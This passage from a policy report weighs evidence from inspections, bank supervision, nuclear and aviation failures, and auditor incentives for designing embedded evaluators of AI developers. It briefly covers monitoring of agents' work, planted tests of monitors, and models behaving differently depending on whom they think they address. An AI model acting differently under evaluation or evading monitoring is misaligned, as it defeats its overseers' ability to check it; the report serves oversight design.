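More frequent readings help less if the people being inspected control the instruments. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local governments switched off their own monitors on days when they forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

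### When the visit is a surprise

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study by Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and colleagues that tested whether these visits affect patients. The researchers examined the records of people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it.

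About 7.0 per cent of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.2 per cent of those admitted at other times. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, or about one death for every 830 patients. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points, or about one in 260. The uncertainty range for the estimate across all hospitals extended almost to zero, so the true effect may be very small.

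Oddly, most of the things inspectors look at barely improved. Patients caught just as many infections in hospital, for example, although staff presumably washed their hands more carefully with an inspector nearby. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses paid more attention to everything, but they don't know what staff did differently.

Surprise inspections kept hospitals from preparing for a particular week, but the safety benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left. The Joint Commission also summarises a study that found hospitals complied more closely with its standards as an inspection approached and less closely afterwards.

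This study can't show whether permanent inspectors would keep deaths at the lower level. People who concentrate hard for a week while strangers watch may not be able to do so all year, and they may stop noticing an inspector who is always there.

### Extra visits to dangerous workplaces

Some inspections have longer-lasting effects. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones the agency had not chosen. Inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, which was as long as the study followed them. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

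These results are good evidence, but not quite as strong as a true randomised trial would provide. According to the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, but the review still rated the evidence as "moderate". The study also covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

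The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to select some of the country's most hazardous workplaces for inspection. This trial was much larger (13,251 workplaces), but its main result was weaker. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces the lottery selected had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The reduction was 4 per cent at those that inspectors actually visited. Chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the review called the evidence suggestive but not yet strong.

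The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the reduction at 9 per cent over five years. Much of the difference probably comes from how the paper treats the comparison group. Inspectors visited 24 per cent of the workplaces in that group within the next three years anyway, which makes the two groups look more alike than if none of those workplaces had been inspected. Correcting for this is reasonable, but it adds assumptions to a simple comparison.

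Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme with a different method. The government gave priority for inspection to workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff, so Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above it with those just below. Inspections reduced injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer by about 20 per cent in the following year. They found no effect after that year, and none on other measures of injury. The result applies only to workplaces near the cutoff.

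Inspecting a dangerous workplace therefore probably prevents some injuries, though the size and duration of the effect differ across these studies. All three measured the effect of inspecting a workplace that might otherwise have gone years without a visit, so they don't show what a fifth visit in the same year would add.

### Why doubling the visits did little in India

An experiment in India comes closer to that question. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of factories. These factories were only slightly more likely than the rest to comply with pollution limits. Some that would have slightly exceeded a limit came in just under it, but total pollution hardly fell.

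The factories could have polluted far less, because most had already installed equipment that sharply reduces pollution when it is running. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, explains why so few of them used it more. The regulator punishes only the worst polluters, sometimes by shutting them down, so an average factory would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day. The article compares this to police trying to stop speeding by impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred.

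The extra visits were also poorly targeted. Inspectors found more factories polluting at one or two times the legal limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator already knew about most of those and was visiting them often. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of all factories less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate is less certain than the experiment's main result because it comes from a mathematical model of how the regulator and the factories behave.

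Even so, the regulator knew little about how much a factory polluted, because it judged a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. The researchers suggest instruments that send readings to the regulator continuously, along with milder penalties that companies are more likely to face. They warn that the instruments might not be enough by themselves. Indian pollution limits refer to the older method of in-person inspection, so the regulator might be unable to punish a factory based on the new readings.

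The Indian experiment chose factories at random, which wasted many of the visits on places where little would change. Its results do little to contradict the argument for random inspections, which is mostly about when inspectors arrive. A regulator can choose a company because of its record and still visit on a day it doesn't expect.

A bad record isn't always the best reason to inspect a company, either. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) point out in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that a workplace with many past injuries may not be the most dangerous one today, or the one most likely to improve after a visit. They estimate that American safety inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if they had used software to predict where a visit would do the most good.

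A visit had a clear effect in California and very little in India, probably in part because the penalties differed. The kind of improvement each company had to make may also matter. A guard on a dangerous machine keeps working after the inspector leaves, while pollution equipment costs money every day it runs. This difference could also help explain why the benefit in hospitals faded so quickly, since it seems to have come from closer attention. In addition, the Indian factories were getting extra visits from a regulator they already knew, whereas the first visit to a neglected workplace may find the faults that are easiest to fix.

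Milder and more certain penalties need not be the same for everyone, and penalties can work better when officials have some freedom to adjust them. Kang and Silveira studied how California enforces its water pollution rules and found that regulators varied penalties mostly to suit each polluter's compliance costs. They estimate that removing this freedom would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance by the most harmful polluters.

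### Banks that examiners visited more, or stopped visiting

Banks resemble AI developers more than factories do, because much of the danger shows up in internal records and outsiders rely largely on what the company reports. American law requires more frequent examinations for banks above a certain size, and that threshold has changed over the years. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used these changes to separate the effect of examinations from other differences between larger and smaller banks.

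More frequent examinations reduced banks' loan losses and increased shareholder returns, according to Sun (2014) in *Discussion of The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*. Sun draws the surprising implication that banks had been passing up a chance to earn more while taking less risk. Perhaps examiners noticed bad loans that managers had missed.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* found that banks that received more supervisory attention made less risky loans than similar banks and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. But it relied on matching similar banks, so some of the difference may have existed already. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, objected that an earlier draft had studied only small community banks and could not support conclusions about large ones. This matters for AI because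 the companies in question are more like the large banks.

A botched office move in the 1980s provides more dramatic evidence. The government ordered the regional supervisor of savings and loans, lenders that specialise in home loans, to move from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department left instead. Two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 institutions.

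Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on poor-quality capital, even though the rules had stayed the same. More of them then failed. These failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close institutions that were already insolvent. In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche note that similar institutions with a different supervisor did not follow the same pattern, which makes the local economy a less likely cause.

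In 1986 regulators in Washington sent in 250 examiners from other parts of the country for six weeks. The 2017 draft reports that the extra risk-taking then stopped. This is some of the clearest evidence that companies respond to supervision itself as well as to the rules. However, it comes from a case where supervision had almost disappeared, which is a much bigger change than replacing quarterly reviews with permanent inspectors.

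Supervisors can also affect banks without visiting them. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* studied an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's remote surveillance of some banks. Those banks did more to manage the earnings they reported, and they seemed to spend more on internal audits to make up for the lost oversight. Investors valued them less. In Brazil, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found that when the central bank acted on problems its software had detected, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and became more careful about lending to weak firms. In both countries the supervisor could act on what the data showed.

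### How far the evidence carries to AI developers

These studies support some claims about AI oversight much better than others.

| Evidence | What probably carries over | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air on announced monitoring days (Zou) | A developer close to a danger threshold may take more care during a scheduled review than after it | Air pollution has a clear legal limit, while AI developers mostly set their own |
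| Fewer deaths during hospital inspections (Miller) | Staff may read safety alerts more carefully while outsiders are present | The effect faded quickly and may not survive a permanent presence |
| Fewer injuries after safety inspections (Levine; Johnson and colleagues) | The first thorough inspection may find faults that are easy to fix | Inspectors already knew what makes a workplace dangerous |
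| Little benefit from doubling visits (Duflo and colleagues) | More reviews may achieve little if bad results have no consequences | AI developers may care more about their reputations than Indian factories do |
| Fewer loan losses with more examinations (Rezende and Wu) | Regular attention may restrain risks that build up gradually | The banks were small, and loan losses are common |
| More risk after supervisors left (Kandrac and Schlusche) | Removing oversight may change a company's behaviour even if its rules stay the same | The change in supervision was extreme |

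Because there are only about five developers, a regulator mainly has to choose what to inspect within each one. An evaluator free to choose could spend a month on the sandbox that holds the most capable agents and ignore a harmless office chatbot. The Indian results suggest that giving equal time to each system on a fixed list would waste much of that month.

They also suggest a problem with the Illinois law, which sets no deadline for acting on an auditor's recommendations. If the state required four audits a year instead of one, a developer might receive the same criticism four times and still do nothing. Publication would put some pressure on the company, but a requirement to respond might improve its conduct more than the three extra audits.

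### Measuring the effect when disasters are rare

All these studies measured events that happen often. Nobody can directly test whether inspections prevent an AI catastrophe, and even serious incidents may be too rare to count. Suppose five developers together average five serious incidents a year, and a new law is meant to halve that number. Two incidents the following year would not show that the law had worked, because if incidents are independent of one another, chance alone would produce two or fewer about one year in eight. Even with 13,251 workplaces in the American safety trial, a 4 per cent reduction in injuries was hard to confirm.

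Regulators could instead measure things that happen every day and plausibly make a serious incident more likely. Charnock and colleagues already want embedded evaluators to check some of these, such as how long safety alerts go unread and how much of agents' work goes unmonitored. Regulators could also track how long known faults go unfixed, and how often monitors and staff catch harmful behaviour that evaluators plant as a test.

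The planted tests are probably the most informative, because the evaluators know how many there were to find. For the other measures, a low number may mean only that the company isn't looking very hard. None of these measures tracks catastrophic risk directly, and indirect measures can miss changes in outcomes. In the hospital study, deaths fell while most of the safety indicators that inspectors use stayed the same.

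The number of incidents that companies report would be a misleading measure of whether inspection works, at least at first. Inspectors often make a company keep better records, so the number can rise as the company becomes safer. In the late 1980s, after the American safety agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. This is why Levine and his colleagues used insurance claims instead of employers' own injury logs. An AI regulator would also want some evidence from outside the developer, such as records from cloud providers or from companies whose systems the developer's AI agents had reached.

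There are too few developers to inspect some at random and use the rest for comparison, but evaluators could randomise within each company. Every Monday, for example, they could toss a coin to decide whether to examine that week's safety alerts, and tell staff only when they arrived. If alerts waited two hours in the weeks with a visit and two days in the others, the visits would clearly be changing behaviour, and the company would be neglecting its alerts the rest of the time. Evaluators could also vary how often they checked different internal systems to find out whether weekly checks achieved more than monthly ones. Six months of this would provide better evidence about AI oversight than studies of factories can.

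The evaluators would need complete records from the weeks when they were absent, just as Zou needed satellite data for the days when air pollution monitors were off. They could also compare how a model behaves in evaluations with how it behaves during ordinary work inside the company.

Once a company knows what the evaluators are counting, it may improve the number without improving anything else. For instance, employees could close safety alerts without reading them, and the average time to close an alert would fall to a few minutes. To detect this, evaluators would have to reopen a random sample of closed alerts and ask what employees had done about each one.

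## Whether inspectors stay independent and see what matters

An evaluator who reopens a closed safety alert is checking someone else's work, which may become awkward after the two have shared an office for a year. Critics of standing oversight fear that inspectors lose their independent judgement as they gain access to a company. Even with access, an inspector can look directly at a fault without recognising it. Official inquiries into failures at an American nuclear plant, a bank and an aircraft factory describe in detail what overseers knew beforehand and why they didn't act on it.

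### Davis-Besse: inspectors on site

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

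The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, although the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the agency that carries out investigations for Congress, describes the signs they knew about:

- In mid-1998 unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the leakage stayed at more than twice its old rate.
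- Boric acid clogged the air coolers so often that staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that, the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
- Filters on the radiation monitors collected particles of rust, which suggested that steel was corroding somewhere.

Inspectors recorded several of these signs but did not follow them up. Because the NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage, the leak looked acceptable and people had a reason to stop asking questions about it. A separate rule required the plant to shut down within 36 hours if staff found a leak in the reactor vessel itself, but nobody had established where the water was coming from.

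Accounts of what happened in spring 2000 differ. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector told GAO that he didn't remember them, but would not have thought them important and would have expected the company to clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the senior resident inspector knew about the deposits but did not tell his supervisor or follow them up. According to FirstEnergy's records, staff had cleaned the lid, but they had left some of the acid on it.

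Other NRC staff might have understood the danger, since some knew of tests in which leaking boric acid corroded steel at about four inches a year. But the resident inspectors did not routinely pass on information they thought unimportant, and the regional office was busy with plants that had worse records. The NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. In 2000 it also stopped including minor issues in its inspection reports, so they no longer mentioned the leak. The narrower criteria that the NRC adopted in 2026 could hide early signs in the same way.

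The NRC also hesitated to shut the plant down. After dangerous cracks turned up at another plant in 2001, it asked the plants most at risk to inspect their reactors by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency agreed to let FirstEnergy wait until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for such a decision and gave no rationale for it for more than a year. The NRC's risk estimate was too low, but it still exceeded the level of risk the agency normally accepts.

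Davis-Besse was inspected often enough, but its resident inspectors lacked the technical knowledge to interpret what they saw, and the NRC had no reliable way of getting their observations to someone who could. On more visits, the same people would probably have recorded the same rust without recognizing what it meant. The NRC objected, fairly, that it has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information, but the inspectors already knew about every one of these signs.

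### Silicon Valley Bank: faults on a list

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its investments, and it relied heavily on deposits too large for government insurance to cover. Examiners had already identified many of the bank's weaknesses. According to the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, the oldest from June 2019.

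The last 16 months went as follows:

- **November 2021.** Examiners issue six findings about the bank's ability to pay depositors in a crisis. They consider rating its governance as deficient but decide they need more support for this, because another Federal Reserve team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.
- **May 2022.** They issue three urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit.
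- **August 2022.** They finally issue the lower rating and plan an agreement that would commit the bank to improvements.
- **December 2022.** They warn senior officials that customers have withdrawn a net $49 billion since the start of the year.
- **March 2023.** The bank fails. The agreement is still a draft.

Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that supervision was "too deliberative" and depended too much on consensus. Examiners noticed problems with the bank's exposure to interest rates in three successive annual examinations but did not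 issue a formal finding until November 2022.

The Federal Reserve was investigating itself, and Michael Barr, who led the review, took over supervision after the policies the review criticises were adopted. The review's account of the pressure on staff may therefore be somewhat one-sided, though the dates it gives are harder to dispute.

More attention from supervisors would have helped in the early years. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and for part of that time supervisors were spending fewer hours on it. Their inspections also lacked depth, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* acknowledges that they missed some of the issues that later brought the bank down. But by December 2022 the bank had a dedicated supervisory team of 15, which knew enough to act and had not yet done so, mainly for lack of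 willingness.

Supervisors had similar problems before Silicon Valley Bank failed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failures of smaller banks. According to the Federal Reserve, many examiners had identified the main risks but had not made the banks deal with them in time.

Requiring officials to gather strong evidence before they intervene protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it can also cause delays like these. A law on AI supervision could reduce this conflict by setting deadlines for correcting the faults inspectors find. If a developer had not corrected a serious fault within, say, 60 days, it would have to stop the activity concerned unless the supervisor gave written reasons for an extension.

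### Boeing: 76 audits in a year

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it the previous September so that others could repair some rivets, and someone had closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing's procedure required a record whenever workers removed a part, which would have triggered an inspection, but nobody made a record.

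The Federal Aviation Administration audited the factory 76 times in the year to September 2023, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The audits led to 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the procedure for removing parts.

Yet the FAA knew that this procedure caused trouble. Between 2018 and 2023, the agency had handled 16 compliance cases involving the procedure, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. Boeing had substantially revised the procedure 11 times in ten years and had repeatedly reminded staff about it. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies, but workers kept removing parts without the required records.

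The NTSB blames this largely on how the FAA planned its audits and kept its records. The planning software rated the whole factory as high risk, but the inspectors who spoke to investigators did not know how it chose what they should inspect. The FAA typically kept enforcement records for only five years, which made an old problem look newer than it was. Its inspectors mostly reported things like misplaced tools, departures from work instructions and gaps in training.

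The FAA inspected Boeing often but lacked one kind of depth, because nobody followed this fault long enough to see whether the remedies worked. It was also too willing to accept another remedy after earlier ones had failed. According to CBS News, the FAA says it has "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing since the accident. It has put more inspectors in the factory, but they could repeat the mistake unless they also track old faults, as the NTSB recommended.

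This fault was also unusually hard to catch in an audit, because an auditor who samples a factory's removal records won't find a removal that nobody recorded. An AI evaluator has the same difficulty with anything an agent does outside the company's monitoring.

### How long overseers had

| Case | An early warning | What happened | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Mid-1998: leakage rises sharply | March 2002: workers find the hole | More than 3½ years |
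| Silicon Valley Bank | November 2021: six findings on liquidity | March 2023: the bank fails | 16 months |
| Boeing | 2018: the FAA has compliance cases on record | January 2024: the panel blows out | At least 5 years |

In each case, even a yearly review would have taken place at least once between the warning and the harm. The delays came after the first signs had reached the overseers, so more frequent visits alone would not have solved the problem. Supporters of continuous oversight sometimes cite resident inspectors and bank examination teams as models, but neither guarantees that anyone will act.

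There are two reasons for caution. Inquiries follow disasters, so the warning signs look clearer in hindsight, and leaks that inspectors catch early rarely get long reports. Overseers of AI may also have far less time, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

None of these inquiries blames bribery or friendship. But the inspectors at Davis-Besse assumed the company would deal with its own problems, which might be a mild form of capture. They also had too little time to follow up on everything, so it is hard to know whether that assumption or the lack of time mattered more.

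### When the company pays its auditor

There is better evidence about money. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to commission a yearly pollution audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement on a randomly chosen half of 473 factories over two years. It changed several things at once:

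1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't.

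The factories responded by cutting emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts. When the same researchers doubled the number of government inspections in Gujarat, total pollution hardly changed. In that setting, making audits more honest seems to have reduced pollution more than adding inspections did.

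Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character or skill. The experiment can't show which change caused most of the improvement, because every factory under the new system got all of them. The auditors were also taking measurements that a second team could repeat. A second team could rerun a test of an AI developer's sandbox in much the same way, but it would struggle to check whether an evaluator had been too kind about the company's safety culture.

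Illinois will use something close to the old Gujarat system, since each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign auditors. If only two or three organisations were qualified, random assignment would add little, but paying auditors from the fund would still help.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

According to Krywko, Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from their reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

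Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers Amodei's plan extremely naive. He expects that evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators would gradually come to see things as the company does, without anyone bribing them.

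Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the company's right to redact. Chiodo thinks a proposal that starts by reserving this right has already failed on safety, while Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what the company removes. Chiodo goes too far, because a report that explained how to get past a company's defences would help attackers. But almost any detail of how a developer trains its models could count as "proprietary". Amodei's promise not to hide bad news would be easier to believe if someone outside the company could read the full report and decide whether to allow each redaction.

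Leicht accepts that evaluators who know a company well may be reluctant to confront it, but thinks the problem is much worse while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators, a choice a government mandate would remove.

An official mandate is a good answer to the worry about evaluators' income and access, but a weaker one to the worry about friendship, since evaluators could still socialize with developers' staff. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had a legal right to be there and did not depend on FirstEnergy for their jobs, yet they trusted the company to clean up. Leicht concedes that social capture would remain unsolved and that the government would need some capacity of its own to oversee the evaluators. That need weakens the argument that officials' lack of expertise is a reason to use private evaluators, though Leicht expects evaluators to be easier to oversee than training runs.

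Whoever oversees the evaluators should also stay out of their decisions. Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington helped decide Silicon Valley Bank's ratings and also graded the San Francisco office that supervised the bank. They rated that office's work on large banks "Strong" for 2022, a few months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve identifies this double role as a potential conflict.

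### What might keep evaluators independent

**Rotation** is the usual remedy for cultural capture. Wills suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, while the NRC now lets resident inspectors stay for ten. The team that took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 soon considered a downgrade, although its predecessors had just rated the bank satisfactory. This gives some support for rotation, but the new team also had more staff and stricter standards to apply. It also needed considerable time to make its first assessments. If an AI evaluator took a year to learn a developer's systems, those systems would have been replaced by then. Replacing one or two people at a time would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once.

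A cooling-off period bars evaluators from working for the company for some time after they leave their post. Wills suggests several years. This gives them less reason to please the company in the hope of a job, which can be a strong temptation given the salaries AI developers can offer. But it does not address friendships between evaluators and company staff, and a long ban could discourage some of the few people qualified to do the work.

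In off-site review, people who have never met the company's staff look at the same evidence. This might have prevented much of the trouble at Davis-Besse, since a corrosion specialist at headquarters could have recognised what the rust meant if the information had been sent there. If embedded evaluators send their reviewers only what they consider important, the reviewers will miss what the evaluators missed. The evaluators should also send a list of things they noticed and could not explain, however trivial these seem.

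The AI Evaluator Forum wants several organisations to evaluate each developer. An evaluator that had grown too friendly with the developer would then risk embarrassment if another reported more serious problems. But requiring several bodies to agree can cause delay. A draft agreement with Silicon Valley Bank had to go through the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the Federal Reserve Board's supervisors and lawyers, and California's banking regulator, and it was not finished before the bank failed. Evaluators should therefore be free to report separately, without first agreeing on a common text.

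**Publication** of findings lets outsiders ask why nothing has been done about them. Bank supervisors keep their findings secret, partly because bad news could start a run on a healthy bank, so the public could not know that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 faults to correct. AI developers have less reason for such secrecy. An evaluator could publish the number of unresolved findings, how serious each one was and how long it had been open without telling an attacker much. Publication works less well if the rules keep small problems out of the reports, as the NRC's did after 2000.

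Of these remedies, central payment and repeated checks have the best evidence, because researchers have tested them in an experiment. Both would also suit embedded evaluators. A second team, paid from the same fund, could repeat a random sample of the evaluators' tests each quarter and publish any differences. Rotation and cooling-off periods are sensible, but the case for them rests more on reasoning and custom.

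### How much evaluators can take in

An independent evaluator still has to find the right evidence. Nuclear plants typically write several hundred reports a month about things that need attention, and resident inspectors can follow up only some of them. AI developers produce far more material to review. When Anthropic widened its search for security incidents in 2026, it covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 working years.

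Random samples are of limited use when what an evaluator is looking for is rare. If one transcript in a million contained something dangerous, those 481 million transcripts would include about 481 of them, but a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any. Evaluators who use software to narrow the search, as METR did at OpenAI, also need to check some of what it rejected. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research group Transluce, objects that random samples also don't help people anticipate problems that haven't happened yet.

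Tests have limits too, because models respond somewhat differently depending on whom they think they are addressing, as researchers at Transluce found.

Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. He exaggerates, since METR learned a good deal from transcripts at OpenAI, but staff can tell an evaluator which documents to read. Talking to employees might also have helped at Davis-Besse, where they had reason to think that managers put production ahead of safety. The NRC's inspections did not directly assess safety culture, so the agency learned the extent of the problem only after the hole was discovered.

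Inspectors need expertise to ask useful questions. Chiodo wants an audit team to include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly examine that role's work. Few evaluating organisations could meet this standard at present. A smaller team could apply it first to the riskiest work, such as building the environments in which agents train.

Evaluators also need to ask questions soon after the work they are checking. After the door-plug accident, the NTSB collected statements from dozens of people connected with the production line and interviewed 17 Boeing workers. None said they knew who had opened the panel. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the work. An evaluator already in the building could have asked about the work the next morning.

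## What closer oversight costs in time, money and innovation

Evaluators who question engineers about their work take up the engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded assessments may slow or displace other work, though they expect standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison to reduce the burden. Critics worry about larger losses, because oversight could use up money and skilled staff, delay new models, discourage companies from starting some projects, and give large companies an advantage over small ones. A scheme can cause one of these problems without the others. A resident team might require 20 salaries without delaying any release, while a single official with the power to approve releases could hold one up for a month.

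### Money and people

Overseeing three to six frontier developers would take 45 to 120 people if each developer had a team of 15 to 20, the size the Federal Reserve used for the largest banking groups in 2014. The cost depends mainly on pay, which would have to be high enough to attract people AI companies also want to hire. The table uses an assumed annual cost of either $500,000 or $1 million per person, including equipment and support.

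| Developers | People per team | Total people | Yearly cost at $500,000 each | Yearly cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 45 | $22.5 million | $45 million |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | $30 million | $60 million |
| 6 | 15 | 90 | $45 million | $90 million |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | $60 million | $120 million |

CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million, which would pay for 30 people at the lower rate if it did nothing else. The $100 million a year proposed for it would cover every arrangement in the table except the most expensive. But the June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would also have CAISI evaluate foreign AI systems, develop tools for detecting AI-generated content and write security guidance for developers. Supervision would probably need its own funding, perhaps from fees like those that banks and nuclear operators pay.

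The leading developers could easily afford such fees. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Even at the higher rate, a team of 20 would cost less than 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at that pace. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter, so its shareholders may not welcome any new expense, but this one would hardly change the loss.

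Finding the people would be harder. METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, took one person three weeks. A team of 15 overseeing one developer for 46 weeks a year would do 230 times as much work. There seems to be no public count of people who could do the job. Many of them already work on developers' safety teams or for the few organisations that evaluate models, so hiring them for oversight could take them from other safety work.

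Developers can reassign staff faster than governments can hire. After its security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). That is more people than the largest supervisory workforce in the table. It suggests that capable engineers can switch to such work fairly quickly, although engineers on a developer's payroll can't serve as its independent evaluators.

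Oversight also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. Not all of this should count as a cost of outside oversight, because a careful company would want such monitoring anyway. Outside evaluators could read the resulting alerts at little extra cost, but they would need more computing power to run their own tests or search millions of transcripts.

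### When a check causes delay

A check delays a project only if something has to wait for it. Suppose a company plans four weeks of its own tests before releasing a model. If a six-week outside review starts on the same day as those tests, it delays the release by two weeks. If the reviewers can't start until the company has finished, the delay is six weeks. A three-week review that runs alongside the company's tests causes no delay unless it finds something serious.

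An embedded evaluator can do most of their work, such as reading logs and questioning staff, while development continues. This can still slow a project a little, since engineers have to answer questions and arrange access. But when approval is required, even a perfectly safe model has to wait for it. If several developers finish models in the same month and only one team is qualified to review them, some will also have to queue.

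The effect of a delay also depends on which step has to wait. A hold on public release postpones income, but the company's researchers can keep using the model. If internal use has to wait too, research may slow, because developers increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. So a rule requiring 45 days' notice before internal use, like the one in the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, could harm a developer more than a 30-day review before release. The company could avoid much of the delay if the rule let it give notice while still training the model.

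Delay is especially expensive for a product that soon becomes obsolete. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European device regulation, describes an economic model in which slow approval discourages development because it uses up part of a device's patent life. An AI model's commercial life may be much shorter than a patent. If a developer released a major model every 110 days, for instance, a 30-day wait would take up more than a quarter of the time each one was new.

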